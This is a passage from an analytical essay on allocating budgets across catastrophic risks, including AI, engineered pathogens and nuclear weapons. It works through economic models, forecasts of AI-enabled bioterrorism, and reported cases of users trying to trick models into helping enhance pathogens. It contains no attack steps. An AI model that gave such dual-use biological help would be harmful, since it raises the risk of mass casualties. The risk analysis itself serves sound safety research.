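$$\Pr(\text{solved by } z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Each doubling of *z* raises the chance of success by the same amount, a pattern that Cotton-Barratt later assumed in the 2015 paper. If the difficulty lies between 1 million and 1 billion dollars, a doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Adding 1 million dollars to a planned total of 10 million raises the chance by about 1.4 points, compared with about 0.14 points for a planned total of 100 million.

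These figures are for a planner who has not started. A planner who has spent 10 million dollars without success knows that the difficulty exceeds 10 million, so the next million has a 2.1 percent chance of solving the problem. After 100 million without success, the chance is 0.43 percent. The first chance is about five times the second, compared with about ten times for a planner who has not started.

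In practice, a planner may not know whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a solver with this uncertainty, who may return to an approach abandoned earlier. This never happens in the model when the difficulty is known. A planner who divides the whole budget in advance cannot go back to an approach in this way.

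Cotton-Barratt also gives cases where the approximation fails. A task may include a large, predictable amount of routine work, so no spending below that amount can succeed. A slow but reliable method may exist, which sets an upper limit on the difficulty and creates a spike in the distribution at that limit. Some problems may have no solution.

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for a whole field containing many different problems. The main evidence is that output has often grown linearly while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. For instance, cumulative approvals of new drugs in the United States rose about linearly while research spending grew exponentially.

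Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns than this early in a field's life and lower ones late. Roland Wagner-Döbler's study of scientific fields, which measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors, found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones. If the square root is right for young fields, effort should be proportional to the square of the product of weight and exposure, so AI receives 18.2 of the 20 units in the square-root row of the table. None of this evidence measures a fall in the probability of a catastrophe, so it supports logarithmic returns only as a starting assumption.

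### Choosing a method

For exponential or logarithmic responses and a single budget, the formulas above are enough to find the optimal allocation. The planner ranks the technologies from highest to lowest return on the first unit of effort, then adds them one at a time, recalculating $\mu$ after each addition, until the next technology's first unit would return less than $\mu$.

Convex programming suits problems with diminishing returns and more complicated limits, such as separate budgets for money and researchers, or a minimum budget for each technology. Standard software solves these problems quickly, and any division of resources that no small change can improve is the best overall.

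Without diminishing returns, that guarantee no longer holds. Udell and Boyd note that such problems are generally hard even to approximate. Their method replaces each response function with its convex envelope, the highest curve with no increasing returns that never rises above the original. They then solve this easier problem and choose a solution at a corner of the optimal set, because solutions in the middle, such as an equal split, can be very bad for the original problem. With one budget, the result falls short of the true optimum by at most the value of the single most valuable project. This guarantee is strong for a funder with hundreds of small projects, but weak in the three-technology example, where AI alone accounts for 10 of the 14 points.

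Lagrange multipliers can help even when response functions have jumps. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows that any allocation the method finds is optimal for the total effort it uses, although the method may not find one for every budget. In the threshold example, with a multiplier of 0.2 points per unit, the planner funds AI and pathogens, which is the best use of 16 units. With a multiplier below 0.125, the planner also funds nuclear weapons and uses 24 units in total. No multiplier gives a total of exactly 20.

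All-or-nothing projects call for integer programming, which searches over combinations of whole projects. Funding projects in order of risk reduction per dollar can miss the best combination. Suppose the budget is 10, one project costs 6 and removes 6.6 points of risk, and two others cost 5 each and remove 5 points each. The first has the best ratio, but funding it leaves only 4, too little for either of the others. Funding the other two instead removes 10 points.

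*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* applies integer programming to 52 possible projects and 16 hazards in Iowa. With no projects, the expected loss is $7.62 billion. Up to a budget of about $900,000, each dollar reduces it by $2,918. Between $10 million and $60 million, the expected loss falls only from $4.50 billion to $4.46 billion, or about 80 cents per dollar, so a planner free to use the money elsewhere would stop earlier. The best set of projects can also change abruptly as the budget grows. One project is in the best set at $600,000, but two others replace it at $700,000. By contrast, when effort is divisible and has diminishing returns, a larger budget never reduces the effort on any project.

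The effectiveness figures in the Iowa model come from letter grades in the state's emergency plan, and the number assigned to each grade was arbitrary. Three other sets of numbers led to largely the same choice of projects, with more changes at a budget of $20 million than at $2 million. The ranking of the grades therefore seems to matter more than the exact numbers, at least for small budgets.

Numerical search is the remaining option when exposures come from a simulation or the response functions have no convenient form. With three technologies, there are only 231 ways to divide 20 units in whole steps, and a computer can try them all. With ten technologies there are about 10 million, and with finer steps the planner has to use a search that may find only a locally best division.

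### Ranking by importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders and advisers use a simpler procedure. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, multiplies three factors: the good done by solving the whole problem, the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, and the proportional increase in effort from one more dollar. The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which for a catastrophic risk is the marginal return.

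The ranking is therefore sound if each factor describes the situation at the current level of effort. In practice, people often treat tractability as a fixed property of a problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that if importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows, returns must be logarithmic.

With the exponential curve, the same shortcut can mislead badly. Suppose 16 units go to AI and half a unit to nuclear weapons. Nuclear work is 32 times as neglected, and the remaining nuclear exposure is a little under half the remaining AI exposure. A planner who assumes equal tractability will conclude that the next unit does about 15 times as much good on nuclear weapons as on AI, but it actually does slightly less than half as much.

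*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that large differences in tractability need a special explanation, so a planner who defends the shortcut by assigning the two problems very different tractabilities would have to supply one. Calling one cause 100 times as tractable as another implies that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that the second has no feasible plan of attack. Current methods may also be able to solve only part of a problem, however neglected it is. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* recommends redefining such a problem to include only that part.

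Neglectedness is also less informative when other funders are competent. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that it is a weak guide if those funders share the planner's values, are well informed and act fairly rationally. Such funders will already have moved their money towards equal marginal returns, so the next dollar may earn the same return in a crowded field as in an empty one. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but thinks they often do.

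Even an accurate ranking only shows where the next dollar should go. In the three-technology example, AI ranks first only for the first 12 units. A planner with a large budget has to rank the technologies again while spending it.

### How people divide a budget among risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people find the best way to divide a budget when they have all the numbers. Participants played the director of an organisation with a hypothetical 100 million dollars to spend on preventing three independent disasters. They had to minimise the chance that any disaster happened, which meant maximising the product of the probabilities of avoiding each one. Each dollar spent on a disaster raised the chance of avoiding it by a fixed amount.

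If $s_i$ is the chance of surviving risk *i* with no spending, $a_i$ the increase per unit of spending and $v_i$ the amount spent, the planner maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(s_i+a_iv_i).$$

Taking logarithms turns this into the water-filling problem, with $s_i/a_i$ playing the role of the effort already made. Elga and colleagues call this ratio "complacency". The planner should spend on the risks with the lowest complacency and raise $s_i/a_i+v_i$ to the same level for each of them.

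For example, suppose the chances of surviving three disasters are 40, 60 and 80 percent, and spending the whole budget on one of them would raise its chance by 30, 36 or 15 points respectively. The ratios of survival chance to gain are 1.33, 1.67 and 5.33. The best division is 67 million dollars for the first, 33 million for the second and nothing for the third, which gives a 34.6 percent chance of surviving all three. An even split gives 30.6 percent. Spending everything on the second, where money has the largest direct effect, gives 30.7 percent.

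The first experiment, in November 2023, used 120 such problems, and each participant solved six. Of 1,199 people recruited in the United States, 783 finished and passed an attention check. These participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy, a measure of spread, is 1.10 for an even three-way split and 0 when all the money goes to one risk. The optimal divisions averaged 0.83, and the participants' divisions averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to risks that responded well to money, but too little to the risks they were least likely to survive.

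The participants' average answers correlated more strongly with a simple rule that treats survival chance and responsiveness as separate considerations (0.84) than with the optimal formula (0.74). The rule's weight on survival chance was 0.97 when fitted to the participants' answers and 3.63 when fitted to the optimal divisions.

In January 2024 a second experiment presented the same problems in two new ways. One group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of it happening. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which is enough to rank the risks correctly. Neither presentation helped, as the correlation with the optimal divisions fell to 0.52 in both groups and the implied weight on survival chance fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of the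 group that saw it failed the attention check, compared with about 34 percent of the other group.

Elga and colleagues also report that average allocations did not differ between presentations. The averages could not have differed, because the three shares in every problem add up to the whole budget, so the average share is always one third. Their stronger evidence is that answers to individual problems were highly correlated across presentations, at 0.83 or more.

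The participants knew the exposures and response functions exactly, so they had no need to spread money evenly as a guard against errors in either. However, they were members of the public, not policymakers, and the problems used survival chances from 1 to 99 percent. In an EA Forum discussion of the paper, Elga agrees that the product objective makes only a modest difference when every survival chance is above 90 percent. It makes no difference in the example with exposures of 10, 3 and 1 percent, where the best division is still 16.0, 4.0 and 0. The tendency to spread money too evenly would matter more in that example, since the equal split leaves 2.2 points more exposure than the optimum.

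Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budget allocations, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that they don't have to combine the separate risks by intuition. Their experiments did not test this suggestion.

### What the static model assumes

The marginal rule gives the right answer to the static problem, and the problem itself rests on six assumptions.

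- The risks are independent. Effort on pathogens does not change AI exposure, and a catastrophe from one technology does not change the probability or the harm of another.
- The budget is fixed. The planner cannot raise more money when the shadow price is high or return some when it is low.
- There is only one period. With two, the planner would also have to choose how many of the 20 units to keep for later.
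- Exposures do not move on their own. AI exposure starts at 10 percent and changes only because of mitigation effort, even if AI systems are becoming more capable.
- The planner knows the response functions, and learns nothing from early spending that would change the division.
- One planner controls all the effort, and no company or government responds by cutting its own safety work or developing the technology faster.

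## When reducing one risk changes the value of reducing another

The static model assumes that work on one risk has no effect on the others. But paying to avert one catastrophe can leave society with less to spend on averting the next. One technology can also contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, as when AI helps someone make a pathogen. And a single measure can reduce several risks.

### Wealth as a link between risks

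A fixed budget links the risks in the basic model, because a dollar spent on AI is no longer available for pathogens. Martin and Pindyck study a second link, through society's wealth, in a model without a fixed budget. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert it. The cost is also a permanent fraction of consumption. A project passes a simple cost-benefit test if willingness to pay exceeds cost.

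Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later one. Without catastrophes, consumption would be 1 at both dates. Two catastrophes are certain to happen by the later date unless the planner averts them, and each halves consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption at both dates. The utility of consuming *C* is −1/*C*, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. Welfare is the sum of utility at the two dates, and values closer to zero are better.

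| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

While both threats exist, society would pay 40 percent of consumption to avert either one. Each project costs 35 percent, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the planner does best by averting exactly one, because society would then pay only 33 percent to avert the other, which is less than its cost.

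The difference between 33 and 40 percent comes from background risk, the risk from everything other than the catastrophe under consideration. A second catastrophe would make people poorer in the future, so any further loss would hurt them more. Averting it therefore lowers the value of averting the first. For the same reason, willingness to pay to avert both is 60 percent rather than 80.

### Choosing which catastrophes to avert

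In the full model, catastrophes of each type strike repeatedly and at random, at a constant average rate, and each one permanently removes a fraction of consumption. Utility is $C^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures risk aversion. The example above used $\eta = 2$. Martin and Pindyck convert the willingness to pay $w_i$ and the cost $\tau_i$ into utility terms,

$$B_i=(1-w_i)^{1-\eta}-1, \qquad K_i=(1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta}-1,$$

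and show that the planner should choose the set of catastrophes *S* that maximises

$$V(S)=\frac{1+\sum_{i\in S}B_i}{\prod_{i\in S}(1+K_i)}.$$

Benefits add, while costs multiply. If the planner has already decided to avert catastrophe 1, adding catastrophe 2 raises *V* only if $1+B_1+B_2$ exceeds $(1+B_1)(1+K_2)$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{B_2}{K_2}>1+B_1.$$

The right-hand side is a hurdle rate, the benefit-cost ratio that the second project must beat. A simple cost-benefit test would set it at 1. Suppose $\eta$ is 3, willingness to pay is 60 percent for the first catastrophe and 20 percent for the second, and averting the second costs 10 percent. The hurdle is then 6.25, but the second project's ratio is only 2.4. The planner should not avert the second catastrophe, even though society would pay twice the cost to avert it if it were considered alone.

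Choosing projects one at a time can also lead to the wrong choices. In another of their examples, with $\eta = 2$, averting catastrophe A costs a third of consumption, and willingness to pay is half of consumption. Catastrophes B and C each cost a fifth of consumption to avert, and willingness to pay is three-eighths for each.

| Catastrophes averted | *V* (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
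| B or C alone | 1.28 |
| A alone | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| A and either B or C | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A planner who starts with the best single project picks A, then adds B or C, and then stops because the third project would lower *V*. The planner therefore misses the best choice, which leaves A out. In general, the planner has to compare every combination of projects, and with seven catastrophes there are 128 combinations. The planner can shorten the search by discarding any project that costs at least as much as society would pay for it, since such a project is never worth including.

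Small projects can interact in the same way if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many minor catastrophes, and for each one willingness to pay is 2 percent and the cost is 1.5 percent. The planner should avert 17 of them if $\eta$ is 2, but only six if $\eta$ is 4.

The complication disappears with logarithmic utility, where $\eta$ equals 1. Losing a given percentage of consumption then reduces utility by the same amount however rich people are, so paying for one project does not increase the utility lost by paying for the next. The planner can avert every catastrophe for which willingness to pay exceeds cost. Martin and Pindyck note that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts $\eta$ between 2 and 5, where this test is unreliable for large projects.

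The planner may also be able to reduce a catastrophe's arrival rate without eliminating it. Removing a fraction *p* of the rate brings a utility benefit of $pB_i$. Society will pay more than half as much to halve a risk as to eliminate it. With $\eta = 2$, for example, if it would pay 50 percent of consumption to eliminate a risk, it would pay 33 percent to halve it.

How far to reduce each risk depends on how costs rise. In Martin and Pindyck's benchmark case, removing 20 percent of a risk and then another 30 percent costs as much as removing 50 percent at once. The planner compares each catastrophe's ratio $B_i/\ln(1+K_i)$ with a common hurdle rate, $1+\sum_j p_jB_j$. The planner eliminates risks with ratios above the hurdle and does nothing about those below it. Barring ties, the planner partially mitigates at most one risk.

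In the three-catastrophe example, the ratio is 2.69 for B and C and 2.47 for A. Eliminating B and C puts the hurdle at 2.2, below A's ratio, so some work on A is worthwhile. That work raises the hurdle, and the planner stops when it reaches 2.47, after removing about 27 percent of A. If costs instead rise steeply as each risk nears elimination, the planner does some work on every risk and equalises marginal returns, as in the static model.

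### Seven catastrophes compared

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough figures for seven catastrophes. In the table, the rate is the average number of events per year, and the loss and cost are percentages of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Rate | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
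| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven projects pass the simple test at both levels of risk aversion, but the planner should never carry out all seven. Higher risk aversion greatly raises the value of averting a climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe. It also raises the hurdle rate, so the projects to avert bioterrorism and storms no longer clear it.

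The table's inputs are too uncertain for it to serve as a ranking. For example, the rate for nuclear terrorism is a rounded average of two estimates, one implying a 50 percent chance of an attack within ten years and the other 5 percent. The cost of averting a mega-virus is a guess. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative. The table covers seven risks and does not include AI.

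### From lost consumption to lost lives

The 2015 model counts only lost consumption, so the survey converted deaths into consumption at a rate of about five to one. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, include deaths in the model. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. Assuming that this value is seven times lifetime consumption and that $\eta$ is 2, they find that one death is as bad as an 88 percent fall in one person's consumption, and that a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption.

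In their cautious scenario, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average, with an average death rate of 4 percent. With $\eta = 3$, society would permanently pay about 10 percent of consumption to eliminate the threat. About two-fifths of that amount comes from the background risk of severe recessions, so deadly catastrophes also interact with economic ones. But the 2015 selection rule no longer holds, and the planner has to calculate welfare separately for each policy.

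The value of a statistical life is also of doubtful use for valuing mass deaths. Multiplying it by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Even if the value of a statistical life is cut from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three times, willingness to pay is still 4 to 9 percent of consumption, far more than governments spend on preventing pandemics.

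Neither model fits extinction well, because both assume that catastrophes can recur and that survivors keep consuming. If consumption could fall to zero, the 2015 utility function would make the loss infinite, and society would pay almost everything for the smallest reduction in the risk. The later model avoids this by giving some value to what survivors do with a dead person's wealth, but that solution doesn't apply to extinction because no one would survive.

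Background risk has the opposite effect on extinction risks. Under the survival formula, eliminating one extinction risk is worth less when another might end the world anyway. Even without extinction, background risk can raise or lower the benefit of averting a catastrophe in a dynamic extension by the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel (2017).

The point about costs does apply to extinction, because programmes that take several percent of the world's consumption make each other harder to afford, whatever they prevent. The effect is tiny for cheap programmes. If a project costs 0.1 percent of consumption and society would pay 5 percent for it, its benefit-cost ratio is about 53 when $\eta$ is 2, so it would clear any hurdle in the examples above. A foundation with 100 million dollars can ignore its effect on society's wealth, though it still has to stay within its own budget.

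### AI as a cause of biological risk

Two risks can be connected even if nobody spends anything on reducing either. If AI enables more people to make a dangerous virus, the risk from pathogens depends on how capable AI systems are and how well their developers guard them.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate, under different assumptions about safeguards, the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's answers were as follows:

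| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of annual risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the safeguards would lower the chance of such an epidemic over that period from about 12 percent to 4 percent. The first safeguard is the order screening already described, and the second is for AI companies to make their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help. A planner who treats AI and biotechnology as separate problems could overlook the second safeguard's value in preventing epidemics.

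These conditional forecasts may not measure cause and effect, because a world where AI matches top virologists by a certain date probably differs in other ways too. Most of the experts also misjudged the pace of AI, expecting it to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a separate model, in which AI helps an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so a planner should give these events much more weight than the 100,000-death threshold might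 suggest.

Whether AI gives novices these abilities is still uncertain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested in a randomised trial.

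The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They may therefore see laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles to an attack. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model how to enhance pathogens or toxins.

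A shared cause also makes catastrophes more likely to threaten the same futures. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes powerful and poorly controlled. If it does, the AI risk is 40 percent and the pathogen risk is 20 percent. Otherwise, both are 1 percent. A planner who knew only the average risks, 8.8 and 4.8 percent, and assumed they were independent would expect eliminating the pathogen risk to raise the chance of survival by 4.4 percentage points. The true gain is 3.2 points, because much of the pathogen risk lies in futures where AI may destroy the world anyway. Halving the chance of poorly controlled AI would add 5 points, more than eliminating the pathogen risk.

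### Should effort go to the technologies an AI would use?

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, draws a very different conclusion from the link between AI and biotechnology. He argues that resources should go mainly to securing dangerous technologies, with superintelligent AI a secondary concern at most. His argument has five steps.

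1. An intelligence that cannot communicate or act on the outside world cannot harm anyone. The danger comes from what it can use, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or persuasive words.
2. Humans already control technologies that could end civilisation, and narrow software helps people use them. Nearly every threat from a superintelligence therefore has an earlier version involving humans.
3. A superintelligence adds one more actor to the number who could end civilisation.
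4. If that number is already large, one more makes little difference.
5. Biotechnology is open to far more people than nuclear weapons are, so it deserves priority.

Sotos supports the fourth step with a formula. If *N* independent actors each have a probability *P* of ending civilisation in any year, its median remaining lifetime is

$$T_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{N\ln(1-P)}.$$

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until it ends is 231 years, and adding one more biologist shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos also describes a ceiling effect. If humans already have a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to that risk.

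The third step is the weak one, because the number of actors is a poor measure of the danger when one of them may be far more dangerous than the rest. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent annual chance of ending civilisation, which the formula treats as equivalent to 50,000 additional biologists. Added to the original 3,000, it cuts the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13 and accounts for 94 percent of the total hazard. Sotos replies that 50,000 humans with the means to end civilisation are a nearer and more probable prospect than such a superintelligence. That forecast may be correct, but the formula provides no evidence for it.

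Sotos also counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million annual chance of ending civilisation, the hazard would be 18 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 4.2 percent, which implies about 0.18 percent a year. That is a hundredth as much, and for a less severe event. At that level the ceiling effect is negligible, so AI could still add substantially to the danger.

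Closing one route to a catastrophe may also reduce the risk from an AI less than the risk from a human. Suppose an AI could try three independent routes, each with a 50 percent chance of success. Its overall chance of success would be 87.5 percent, and closing one route would reduce this only to 75 percent. A human attacker who knew only that route would have no chance left. Sotos accepts that a superintelligence might invent new weapons but points out that it would not need to if the old ones were still available.

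Despite these problems, Sotos identifies a real advantage of securing biotechnology. Better controls protect against people who are dangerous today and also leave a future AI with fewer means of attack, even if nobody can predict its behaviour.

### Measures that reduce several risks

A planner can include such measures by adding a cross-effect to the basic model. With exponential response functions, the exposure to risk *i* becomes

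$$R_i=r_i\exp\!\Big(-a_{ii}e_i-\sum_{m\ne i}a_{im}e_m\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is the exposure with no effort, $e_m$ the effort spent on measure *m*, and $a_{im}$ its effectiveness against risk *i*. The sum is the cross-effect, the protection that risk *i* receives from measures aimed mainly at something else. The marginal return on a measure is now the total fall in weighted exposure across all the risks, $\sum_i w_ia_{im}R_i$.

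In an invented example, a planner has 10 units to allocate among measures against AI and pathogen risks. The exposure to each risk is 3 percent, and the two risks have equal weights. The AI exposure includes catastrophes in which an AI system itself uses a pathogen. Safeguards on AI models have an effectiveness of 0.10 against the AI risk only, and vaccine stockpiles have the same effectiveness against the pathogen risk only. Screening DNA orders has an effectiveness of 0.07 against each risk.

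| Use of the 10 units | AI exposure | Pathogen exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on model safeguards | 1.10% | 3.00% | 4.10% |
| All on vaccine stockpiles | 3.00% | 1.10% | 4.10% |
| Half on each of these | 1.82% | 1.82% | 3.64% |
| All on screening | 1.49% | 1.49% | 2.98% |

Screening is the second-best measure against each risk but the best use of the whole budget. An AI safety funder and a biosecurity funder who each considered only their own field would both reject it. In this symmetric case, screening beats the specialised measures if its effectiveness exceeds 0.05, half of theirs.

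The advantage is smaller when one risk dominates. If the AI exposure starts at 10 percent, the first unit does more good on model safeguards than on screening. The planner should spend 3.6 units on safeguards, which brings the AI exposure down to 7 percent, and the remaining 6.4 units on screening. Total exposure then falls to 6.4 percent, compared with 6.7 percent if all the money goes to safeguards.

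Shared measures can also make it worthwhile to avert a risk that would otherwise fail to clear the hurdle rate. Martin and Pindyck suggest that a programme against nuclear terrorism might help to prevent bioterrorism, and their model can treat the two as one catastrophe. With $\eta = 4$ in their survey, the planner averts nuclear terrorism at a cost of 3 percent of consumption but should not pay another 3 percent to avert bioterrorism. On the same figures, a joint programme to avert both would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 4.8 percent.

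Adding up the separate benefits of several measures can exaggerate their combined effect. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layers of defence against AI-enabled bioweapons, after scientists showed that AI can help produce new viruses. Suppose AI safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers, and DNA screening stops 90 percent of those who reach it. Out of every 100 attackers, screening would stop 90 if it were the only defence, but with the safeguards already in place it would stop only nine of the ten who get past them. It would stop fewer still if those ten were better than average at evading screening.

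A cross-effect can also be negative. Sotos observes that software for predicting a drug's side effects contains knowledge that could help someone design a harmful molecule. Suppose each unit spent on new biological software removed 0.3 percentage points of risk from natural pandemics but added 0.2 points of risk from engineered ones. If the two risks were weighted equally, the net reduction would be only 0.1 points per unit. A measure that removed 0.15 points per unit from natural pandemics and had no effect on engineered ones would reduce total risk more.

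## How much to spend, and whether to spend early or late

The static model divides a fixed budget. A society setting its own budget has to compare safety with everything else the money could buy. It also has to decide when to spend, since saved money can grow and early work may turn out to address the wrong problem.

### The size of the budget

Jones treats the total as a choice between consumption now and a better chance of staying alive. Each person has income *y*, spends *e* on mitigation and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period an AI catastrophe kills everyone with probability $R(e)$. People choose *e* to maximise

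$$u(c)+\big(1-R(e)\big)\,\beta V,$$

where $u(c)$ is the utility of consuming *c*, *V* is the utility of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and $\beta$ discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best choice, the utility lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the extra safety it buys:

$$u'(c)=-R'(e)\,\beta V.$$

Multiplying both sides by *e* and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ gives a condition on *s*, the share of income spent on mitigation:

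$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{-R'(e)\,e}{R(e)}\times R(e)\times\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending (the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent), the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. For a lower bound, Jones supposes that the risk is 1 percent and that 1 percent more spending cuts it by 0.01 percent of its current level. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times the average American's annual consumption. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend roughly 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

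The full model uses the exponential curve described earlier and a ten-year period. In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the risk with no spending is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. These shares exceed the lower bound mainly because spending is more effective under this curve. At the baseline optimum, increasing spending by 1 percent cuts the risk by about 0.27 percent of its current level. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges.

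| Assumptions | Average optimal share of GDP | Runs where the optimum is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, only people now alive count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same risk, an equal number of future people also count | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, only people now alive count | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Society should spend nothing on mitigation when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as $\xi T W<1$, where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years in the period, and $W$ is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the optimal spending would be zero.

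However, these shares are too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by about 0.33 percentage points. After adjusting for age and discounting, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth only 0.4 years of consumption, about a quarter of what it costs. The shares are too high because the equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one.

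With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, so optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Optimal spending becomes positive when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and reaches about 8 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent. Counting future people as in the table would justify spending about 2.7 percent of GDP a year even at a risk of 1 percent. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are too high as well.

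A smaller budget is easier to defend. In a talk in August 2025, Jones said that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. With all American lives valued at $3,000 trillion, as before, $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. Jones's baseline curve implies a fall of only about 0.001 points, but that curve is a guess, and the first money spent in a neglected field may reduce risk by far more than the curve implies. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, puts annual spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions on AI itself.

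### Preparing for early or late arrival

Jones spreads spending evenly over the years before the danger. Cotton-Barratt asks which arrival date the work should prepare for. The 2015 paper divides AI safety into an early problem, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and a late one, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. With logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt's formula for comparing two risks becomes

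$$\frac{v_E}{v_L}=\frac{p_E}{p_L}\times\frac{n_E}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_E},$$

where *v* is the value of a little more work, *E* stands for early and *L* for late. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

- **Relative probability**, $p_E/p_L$. The median of eight estimates was 0.22, so early arrival seemed about a fifth as likely as late arrival.
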